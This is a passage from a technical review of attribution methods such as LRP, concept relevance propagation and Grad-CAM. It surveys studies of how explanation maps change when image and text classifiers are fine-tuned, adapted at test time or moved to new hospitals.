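*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP), a version of LRP that can separate such features. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which applies one filter at every position in the image. CRP runs LRP down to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, and continues to the pixels. The resulting map shows the relevance that passed through that channel. If the shares in which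 LRP's rules divide relevance don't depend on the relevance itself, the maps for all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP map.

The small network has already produced a case that CRP would catch. When fine-tuning changed its output weights from (2, 1) to (1, 3), the object pixel had a z-plus relevance of 5 both before and after. Treating h₁ and h₂ as channels shows what happened:

| Channel | Object's relevance, native | Object's relevance, modified | D |
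|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| h₂ | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 0 |

To interpret a channel map, the reader must also know what the channel responds to. Achtibat and colleagues find the images in which the channel was most relevant to a class, rather than most active, because a strongly active channel may have little influence on the output. They then show only the parts of those images that are relevant to the channel.

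The researchers demonstrate the method on a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted body. The ordinary map marked mainly the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but didn't show whether colour or shape mattered. The example pictures for one channel were all red, and those for another showed only black or brown eyes, which suggests that colour mattered. Yet the most relevant feature was a dotted texture on the bird's body. The researchers named these features by interpreting the example pictures, so the names are less certain than the relevance values.

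### Finding the same channel in two models

To subtract channel maps, an analyst has to know which channel in the modified model corresponds to each channel in the original. Channel 10 in one network need not correspond to channel 10 in another, because swapping two channels, together with the weights applied to them, leaves every output the same.

Fine-tuning starts from the original model's channels, so matching channels before and after is easier than matching them between two separately trained networks. But training can change what a channel responds to. A channel for red might start to respond to orange too, or share the detection of red with another channel. If its relevance then rises, this could be because later layers rely on it more or because it now detects more things. These explanations call for different conclusions, but the channel's relevance alone can't distinguish them.

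Channels match exactly between the two models if fine-tuning left their layer and everything below it frozen. Each channel then has the same output in both models for every image, so a change in its relevance can come only from the layers above. If every layer changed, comparing each channel's example pictures before and after fine-tuning would at least show which channels kept their meaning.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, offer another set of units to compare. Single neurons in transformers often respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a sparse autoencoder on the image embeddings of CLIP. This is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each embedding from a few of them:

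x = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + b + error

Here vᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, aᵢ is how strongly it is present in the image, and b is a constant. The dictionary has 30,000 directions, of which at most 64 are used for each image. A direction's influence on the similarity y between an image and a caption is scored as its strength times its gradient, aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ. This is gradient times input applied inside the model, not LRP, and it produces no pixel map. Removing directions in order of this score reduced CLIP's output faster than removing them in the order given by any other method tested, including integrated gradients.

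The scores can also reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected. Dreyer and colleagues flagged any direction whose score on a new image was more than three standard deviations above its average for the class. Some of the cases they found involved captions with double meanings, such as "crane" for both a bird and a machine. A person still had to inspect each flagged direction and decide whether it was a fault.

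Their study of skin cancer comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. They trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a medical version of CLIP. Two influential directions responded to a red or pink tint in the background, which pushed the classifier towards predicting that the lesion was harmless. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. A tint covers much of the image, so a pixel map would have no obvious spot to highlight.

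Adding red lowered the first classifier's melanoma accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, but lowered it by only 5.1 points for a second classifier trained on embeddings in which the amount of the red direction was randomly varied. The red direction also changed from evidence against melanoma in the first classifier to evidence for it in the second, which may be reasonable if the redness belongs to the lesion.

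This comparison works because both classifiers use the same frozen embeddings, so the directions mean the same thing in each. If fine-tuning changes the encoder, a dictionary trained on the native model may reconstruct the modified model's embeddings poorly. Anything the modified model learned that the dictionary can't represent would end up in the reconstruction error, so analysts would need to report the size of that error for both models.

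### What relevance can't tell us about behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution can reveal what a model would do if an input changed. They imagine a user who sees only the attribution for one image and has to choose between two possibilities, for example that brightening a pixel raises the score or that it lowers it. Their main theorem concerns methods with two properties:

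- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the model's average output on a set of baseline inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. If the class of models is rich enough, no way of inferring a model's behaviour near an image from such a method's attribution is guaranteed to beat a random guess. The proof starts with a model that has any desired behaviour near the image, then changes the model far from the image to produce any chosen attribution. This works because a complete method also depends on what the model does at the baseline. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the image and receive the same attribution.

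As stated, the theorem doesn't cover LRP, because LRP has no baseline and two networks that compute the same function can have different LRP maps. Using an all-zero image as the baseline doesn't make the theorem apply to LRP-0. In a network without biases, LRP-0 relevances add up to f(x) − f(0), as completeness requires, but doubling every pixel value doubles the score, so the network can't have the arbitrary local behaviour that the proof needs. Biases remove that restriction but break completeness. With a bias of −1 on h₁ in the original small network, f(x) − f(0) is 5, while the LRP-0 relevances add up to 7.

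LRP can still fail in the same way. In the example with k₁ and k₂, the background has a z-plus relevance of 1 in both models. Brightening it slightly leaves the native model's score unchanged but lowers the modified model's score, and a reader couldn't infer this difference from the two z-plus maps.

LRP-0 does better for tiny changes to pixel values. In a ReLU network, dividing a nonzero pixel's LRP-0 relevance by its value gives the gradient, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to small enough changes. This guarantee doesn't extend to larger changes, which may switch neurons on or off.

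Their experiments suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived models. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one input feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were almost always near random guessing. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method they tried was close to chance on images. They didn't test LRP. They also changed only one pixel at a time, while difference maps are usually read by region, so the results may be too pessimistic for those maps.

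They recommend instead defining the question precisely and running the model many times. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a 5% change in pixel values with over 90% probability and no false alarms, as long as the output can't change faster than the input. This worst-case figure is high, but it supports using a difference map to choose regions and then editing those regions to test a claim.

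*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models that use the features differently. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so two fine-tuning runs could produce models that rely on different pixels without differing meaningfully in what they recognise, which is another reason to compare regions rather than individual pixels.

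Someone can also train a model to show altered maps while its predictions stay the same.

### Maps that shift when the model hasn't changed

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then kept both models fixed and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi, which gave 303,768 decisions per model.

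They used Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, none of which is LRP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image. For each map, they divided the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A value of 1 means the chest received attribution only in proportion to its area.

The median concentration of the DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps on the chest barely changed across all positive findings (−0.010 at Stanford and −0.011 in Hanoi), but the maps for some individual findings changed more. At Stanford, they became significantly less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings, including an enlarged heart (−0.230) and a collapsed lung (−0.193). In Hanoi, the same happened for four of ten findings. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps became more concentrated at Stanford, by 0.203 overall. In Hanoi, they became less concentrated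 for four findings and more concentrated for two.

These shifts did not indicate whether the models were right. At the NIH, a correct positive finding had a more concentrated DenseNet map than a wrong one only 48% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In Hanoi the figure was 62%. The model's confidence was a better guide, at 65% at the NIH and 69% in Hanoi. Adding map concentration to an error detector based on confidence never raised its AUROC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector for the DenseNet worse. That detector was trained at the NIH, where findings with concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, but in Hanoi such findings were less likely to be wrong.

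The Grad-CAM maps had passed a weight-randomisation test. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to 0.03 for the DenseNet and −0.13 for the transformer. The maps depended on what the models had learned, but they still couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

In the DenseNet's class activation map, the values before Grad-CAM removes the negative ones add up to a fixed multiple of the logit minus its bias. The map therefore shows where the evidence for the score lies but doesn't independently check the score. The same is true of an LRP map that conserves relevance. A confident false alarm also has plenty of evidence behind it, and in these X-rays that evidence was usually in the chest, as it was for a correct finding.

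## What studies of changed models have found

In the LRP studies in this section, researchers computed maps for each model, then compared them by eye or reduced them to a few numbers. None subtracted one model's map from another's pixel by pixel. In some cases the models differed in more than fine-tuning, which limits what the maps can show about its effects.

### A Fisher-vector model and a deep network

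In the comparison that exposed the copyright tag on horse pictures, Bach and colleagues also measured how much each model used the surroundings of an object. PASCAL VOC 2007 has a box drawn around each object, so they divided the average relevance of the pixels outside the box by the average inside it:

μ = (average relevance outside) / (average relevance inside)

This ratio can be low even when the background matters a lot. If the box covers a quarter of the picture and holds half of the relevance, μ is only 1/3.

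The Fisher-vector model generally had higher ratios than the network. Its ratios were especially high for boats and aeroplanes, which usually appear with water or sky, and also high for indoor objects such as chairs and sofas. They were low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, which all appear on streets, so a street in the background doesn't help a model tell them apart.

On boats, the Fisher-vector model had an average precision of 70.88% and the network had 77.20%. Most of the Fisher-vector model's relevance lay on the water below the boat, while the network's lay on the boat. Bach and colleagues predict that the Fisher-vector model would do much worse on boats out of the water, but they didn't test this.

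The ratio can't show which features of the object a model uses. For sheep, the Fisher-vector model had a low ratio but an average precision of only 49.58%, compared with 74.04% for the network. The maps suggest that the Fisher-vector model used the texture of the wool and ignored the sheep's outline, which the network used. Both features lie inside the box. The ratio also failed to reveal a flaw in the network. Aeroplanes were among the classes with the network's lowest ratios, yet later clustering of LRP maps showed that it had learned to treat padded borders as a sign of an aeroplane.

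The two models differed in nearly everything, so the study can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The network started from a trained classifier and was then trained on the 2012 edition of the dataset, while the Fisher-vector model was trained on the 2007 edition and worked at a higher resolution. Bach and colleagues also used different LRP settings, applying LRP-ε with ε = 100 to the Fisher-vector model but listing both LRP-ε and the alpha-beta rule for the network. In the small network from the earlier examples, switching from LRP-0 to z-plus raises μ from 0.17 to 0.40 with no change to the model, so some of the gap between the two classifiers may come from the rules.

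### Face classifiers with different starting weights

Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues (2017) came closer to a before-and-after comparison in *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification*. They trained the same architectures from different starting weights on Adience, a set of 26,580 photographs of 2,284 people, labelled with gender and one of eight age groups.

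The study used the same LRP rules for every network. It applied LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 in the convolutional layers. In some of the lowest layers, it spread each neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs, which gave the maps a similar level of detail even though the networks' filter sizes differed.

One study compared two versions of VGG-16 for classifying age. The first started from ImageNet weights, and the second from weights trained on ImageNet and then on IMDB-WIKI, a collection of 523,051 face pictures. Relevance in the second version was more concentrated on facial features, while the first version gave more relevance to backgrounds and clothing. After training on a mixture of differently aligned faces, the second version reached 62.8% accuracy and the first reached 56.5%.

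The extra stage didn't improve gender recognition, where accuracy was 92.2% with it and 92.6% without. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet weights were already a good starting point and that learning to estimate age in the extra stage has little to do with recognising gender.

One study compared GoogleNet trained from random weights with GoogleNet fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. To classify gender, the fine-tuned network used larger parts of the face. The network trained from scratch relied on single features, such as eyebrows and lips for women, and the nose, chin and uncovered ears for men.

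To see whether the networks had learned something robust, the team used two versions of the photographs. In one, they had only rotated the faces to make them level. In the other, software had also warped each face to bring its features closer to standard positions, which often stretched children's faces. The table shows networks that learned from rotated faces:

| Network and task | Starting weights | Accuracy on rotated faces | Accuracy on warped faces | Drop (points) |
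|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet, gender | Random | 88.9% | 86.0% | 2.9 |
| GoogleNet, gender | ImageNet | 91.6% | 90.0% | 1.6 |
| GoogleNet, age | Random | 53.3% | 46.4% | 6.9 |
| GoogleNet, age | ImageNet | 57.4% | 53.6% | 3.8 |
| CaffeNet, gender | Random | 87.8% | 84.6% | 3.2 |
| CaffeNet, gender | ImageNet | 90.6% | 88.5% | 2.1 |
| CaffeNet, age | Random | 52.3% | 46.1% | 6.2 |
| CaffeNet, age | ImageNet | 52.1% | 48.8% | 3.3 |

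Pre-training reduced the drop in all four comparisons. The last two rows are the most informative, because pre-training slightly lowered CaffeNet's accuracy on familiar faces but nearly halved its loss on unfamiliar ones.

Lapuschkin and colleagues link this robustness to the networks using more of the face. That is plausible, but they judged the maps by eye, reported no relevance totals for the face or background, and didn't cover the eyebrows or the background to see whether the networks' answers changed. The accuracy figures support the claim that pre-training makes the networks more robust, but the explanation for this rests on a small number of maps.

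### Noise training with a matched control

Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, used a stronger design. They fine-tuned every layer of an ImageNet-trained VGG-19 on 20,800 greyscale pictures from 16 categories. The training mixed clean pictures with pictures in two kinds of noise, one independent from pixel to pixel and one with cloud-like patterns. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on the same categories for the same number of epochs (passes through the training pictures), using only clean pictures. Differences between the two models are therefore due to the noise or to chance variation between runs, not to further training on the 16 categories.

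They made each test picture by mixing an object picture S with a noise picture N:

T = wS + (1 − w)N

A weight of w = 1 gives a clean picture, and w = 0 gives pure noise.

They computed LRP maps for the correct category in both models, whatever the models predicted, with these rules:

| Layers of VGG-19 | Rule |
|---|---|
| 15 to 19 (nearest the output) | LRP-0 |
| 9 to 14 | LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 |
| 2 to 8 | LRP-γ, γ = 0.05 |
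| 1 | Bounded input, −1.99 to 2.44 |

The small γ keeps more negative evidence than the z-plus rule would, but after the backward pass the researchers set negative relevance to zero and rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1. The maps therefore can't show whether noise training reduced the evidence against the correct category, or whether total relevance rose.

The human data came from 20 people who each watched 800 pictures emerge slowly from noise. They stopped each picture when they thought they could name the object, then used a mouse to paint the parts they had relied on. Jang and colleagues averaged the painted areas from everyone who had named the object correctly. The mouse left thick strokes, so they blurred the LRP maps slightly before computing their correlation with the human maps and the overlap between the highlighted areas.

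When w was 0.8 or higher, both models' maps matched the human maps well. In heavier noise, only the noise-trained model's maps matched them reliably. An analyst who compared the models only on clean pictures could have concluded that noise training had little effect on where relevance lay.

The poor maps in heavy noise may only reflect poor accuracy, though. The standard versions of VGG-19 and seven other networks lost most of their accuracy as w fell from 0.6 to 0.4, and a model that can't detect the elephant in the noise is unlikely to place relevance on it. Comparing maps only on noisy pictures that both models classified correctly would help to show whether the maps differ for any other reason.

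Each picture had one human map, drawn at the noise level where people stopped. Jang and colleagues compared this map with LRP maps at every noise level. The high match on clean pictures therefore means that the models' LRP maps of a clear object resembled what people reported using when they could barely see it.

The noise-trained model also resembled people on a measure that doesn't involve LRP. For each picture, the researchers found the value of w at which a model reached 90% accuracy and the value at which people recognised the object. Across pictures, the correlation with the human values was 0.53 for the noise-trained model and 0.24 for the control. The correlation between two halves of the human group was 0.94.

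Noise training barely changed the weights in the first layer and the last two, but clearly changed those in the layers between them. Comparing weights before and after training is a helpful check to run alongside difference maps, because it shows which layers relevance must pass through before it reaches the pixels. In VGG-19, much of the change was above many convolutions, so a rule such as z-plus could have hidden it.

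### Relevance over the course of training

Some changes in relevance maps may occur in almost any training run. Terzieva, Muschalik, Hofman and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions During Training of Neural Networks*, computed LRP and Grad-CAM maps repeatedly while training networks on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten categories). They summarised each map by its overall magnitude and its entropy, which is low when a few pixels hold most of the attribution.

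As training went on, relevance in the maps became larger and more concentrated (lower in entropy), whether or not the network did well on new images. This therefore also happens in networks that are overfitting, or memorising details of their training images that don't help with other images.

The increase in size is expected with LRP because logits tend to grow during training. The fall in entropy is more interesting, since multiplying a whole map by a constant doesn't change the entropy of its relevance shares. A map that becomes "more focused" after fine-tuning may therefore reflect only the additional training. A control run of the same length would reveal this. In Knights's study, the control accounted for part of the fall in entropy.

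The trend was clearer for LRP than for Grad-CAM. Terzieva and colleagues report that the Grad-CAM values were very volatile and gave no significant results. Their plots include only positive LRP values, and they leave tests on other architectures and datasets to future work.

### Less relevance on a shortcut and better accuracy

There is only weak evidence that lower relevance on a shortcut goes together with higher accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer helps. Engineers want both changes when they fine-tune a model to stop it using the shortcut.

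In the horse pictures, high relevance on the copyright tag did accompany reliance on it, but nobody had repaired either model. The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues comes closer to a repair, because they spread the watermark evenly over the classes so that it no longer helped predict the class. Both LRP variants still gave the watermark high importance in the resulting networks, so an engineer looking only at relevance could have concluded that the repair had failed.

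Kauffmann and colleagues removed CLIP's text-sensitive feature maps, and Dreyer and colleagues trained a model with varied amounts of red. Both changes improved accuracy on edited pictures, but neither result shows whether a fall in pixel relevance would have predicted the improvement.

To test whether a fall in the shortcut's share of relevance indicates a successful repair, researchers would need to compare several repaired models of varying quality. They could measure how much each model's relevance share for the shortcut and its accuracy on pictures without the shortcut changed, then check whether the models with the largest falls in relevance also improved the most. They would need to include failed repairs, because they couldn't tell from successful ones alone whether relevance distinguishes success from failure.

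### Chest X-rays before and after unfreezing

Outside LRP, the closest study to a before-and-after comparison is by Elangovan and Ting, who used LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. They trained networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. For the first ten epochs, they trained only the new upper part of each network, and for the next ten they also trained previously frozen layers. They compared maps from epoch 8 with maps from epoch 19.

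They scaled each map from 0 to 1, marked every location above 0.2, and measured the overlap between the marked areas. They also computed the correlation between the full maps. The two measures rank the networks quite differently:

| Method | Network | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 |
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 |
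| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 |
| Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 |

Elangovan and Ting emphasise that the most stable network by overlap depends on the attribution method. In their results, the most stable network also depends on whether stability is measured by overlap or correlation. Under both methods, ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap but the highest correlation. InceptionV3 has the highest overlap under LayerCAM and the lowest correlation. This may be because two diffuse maps can both exceed 0.2 over much of the image and overlap well, even if their peaks are in different places.

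The overlap also depends on the disease. For InceptionV3, changing from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++ reduced it from 0.720 to 0.404 on COVID-19, but only from 0.767 to 0.725 on lung opacity. Tuberculosis gets more than half the weight in the overall averages, though it made up 4.2% of the 3,354 test images. This keeps common classes from dominating, but it makes the averages depend heavily on at most about 140 X-rays.

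The comparison used only correctly classified images, so corrected mistakes can't explain the changes. But the later networks had also trained for 11 more epochs, and no control kept the layers frozen for that time, so the study can't separate the effect of unfreezing from that of longer training. The researchers hypothesize that the layout of each network's connections explains its stability.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compared a vision transformer trained with a frozen backbone (the pre-trained part below the new output layer) with one whose backbone could change. JSS, a score for the explanations, was 0.17 higher with the frozen backbone, which the paper interprets as a sign of more stable explanations. Accuracy was 73.83% with the frozen backbone and 81.31% when the backbone could change. Stable explanations are therefore not a good goal by themselves, because engineers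 can get them by limiting what the model learns.

The same paper tested 12 combinations of model and explanation method and found that 11 were stable. It attributes the exception to numerical problems in a rule meant to preserve relevance, not to the model. It is worth checking for such problems before interpreting a sudden change in a map as a change in the model.

### Models that adapt while in use

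Models can also change after deployment through test-time adaptation, which adjusts them to the unlabelled images they receive, for example when a hospital starts using a different microscope. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) compared such methods across five architectures and two datasets. Its stability index summarises how much the explanations changed, with 1 meaning no change, so its values aren't gains or losses in LRP relevance.

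| Adaptation method | Change in AUROC | Change in calibration error | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | −0.134 | +0.199 | 1.000 |
| ROID | −0.039 | +0.020 | 0.924 |
| BN-Adapt | −0.016 | +0.010 | 0.786 |
| EATA | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| SAR | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.934 |

T3A lowered AUROC and raised calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy) by far the most, yet its explanations didn't change at all, so using the index as a warning sign would have missed the worst failure. BN-Adapt changed the explanations most but did much less damage.

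T3A probably gets a perfect score because it adjusts only the final classifier and leaves the features unchanged, so an explanation that depends mainly on the features would stay the same. When fine-tuning changes only the upper layers, z-plus maps can likewise stay the same and fail to show the change.

In the benchmark, explanations also changed more in convolutional networks than in transformers. The average index was 0.806 for EfficientNet-B3 and 0.898 for ResNet-50, and higher for the transformers. Batch normalisation may explain part of this difference. BN-Adapt replaces the averages stored in batch normalisation layers with ones computed from the new images, while transformers such as ViT-B/16 use layer normalisation, which stores no averages. If so, the result partly reflects how these adaptation methods work and might not hold for ordinary fine-tuning.

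### Changes from one epoch to the next

*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) measures how much text classifiers' attributions to words and word fragments change between successive epochs of fine-tuning. This shows when the attributions change, which comparing only the models before and after fine-tuning can't show. The paper defines the stabilisation point as the first epoch at which the change becomes small and then stays small.

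The paper reports that explanations often stabilise before accuracy on familiar data peaks. It also reports that some drift continues afterwards while accuracy improves little, and says this is consistent with a shift towards shortcuts. Its claim that stopping near the stabilisation point can preserve or improve robustness is less secure, because the preprint still contains a note by its authors that they could perhaps remove this claim.

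The same measurement is easy to make with LRP. If R₀ is the native model's map and Rₜ is the map after epoch t, the changes between epochs add up to the full difference map:

D = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁)

This also shows a weakness of any definition based on small steps. If a watermark gains 0.1 in relevance per epoch, its relevance rises by 2 over 20 epochs, although no single step looks important. If the steps instead alternate between equal gains and losses, the total movement is the same but the relevance ends where it started. Drift can also fall just because the training program makes smaller weight updates over time, as many do. Researchers should therefore measure the distance from the native map as well as from the previous epoch.

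### Which findings recur

The most consistent result is that models with similar accuracy can have different explanation maps. Studies found this using LRP on images of horses and methods related to Grad-CAM on X-rays, so it doesn't depend on one explanation method. In the opposite case, T3A left explanations unchanged while the model got much worse.

In two LRP studies of VGG-16 networks, training on faces moved relevance towards facial features. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw this in networks that estimated age, and Crawford and colleagues saw more relevance on the eyes and nose in networks pre-trained on faces. It is unclear whether the finding extends to other architectures.

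Maps often become more concentrated as training continues. This happened to LRP maps during ordinary training and to the attention maps in the study by Knights. Judging by the X-ray study's entropy-based measure, it probably also happened in five of that study's six combinations of network and method. The exception was InceptionV3 with Grad-CAM++, where the maps seem to have spread out, although the same network's LayerCAM maps became slightly more concentrated.

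Claims about which architecture has the most stable explanations are much less consistent. The stability ranking of the three X-ray networks changed with the attribution method and the measure of similarity, and the advantage of transformers in pathology may come from the way the models adapted. Chapagai and colleagues found that moving to another hospital shifted maps even without training, in directions that depended on the architecture and the medical finding.
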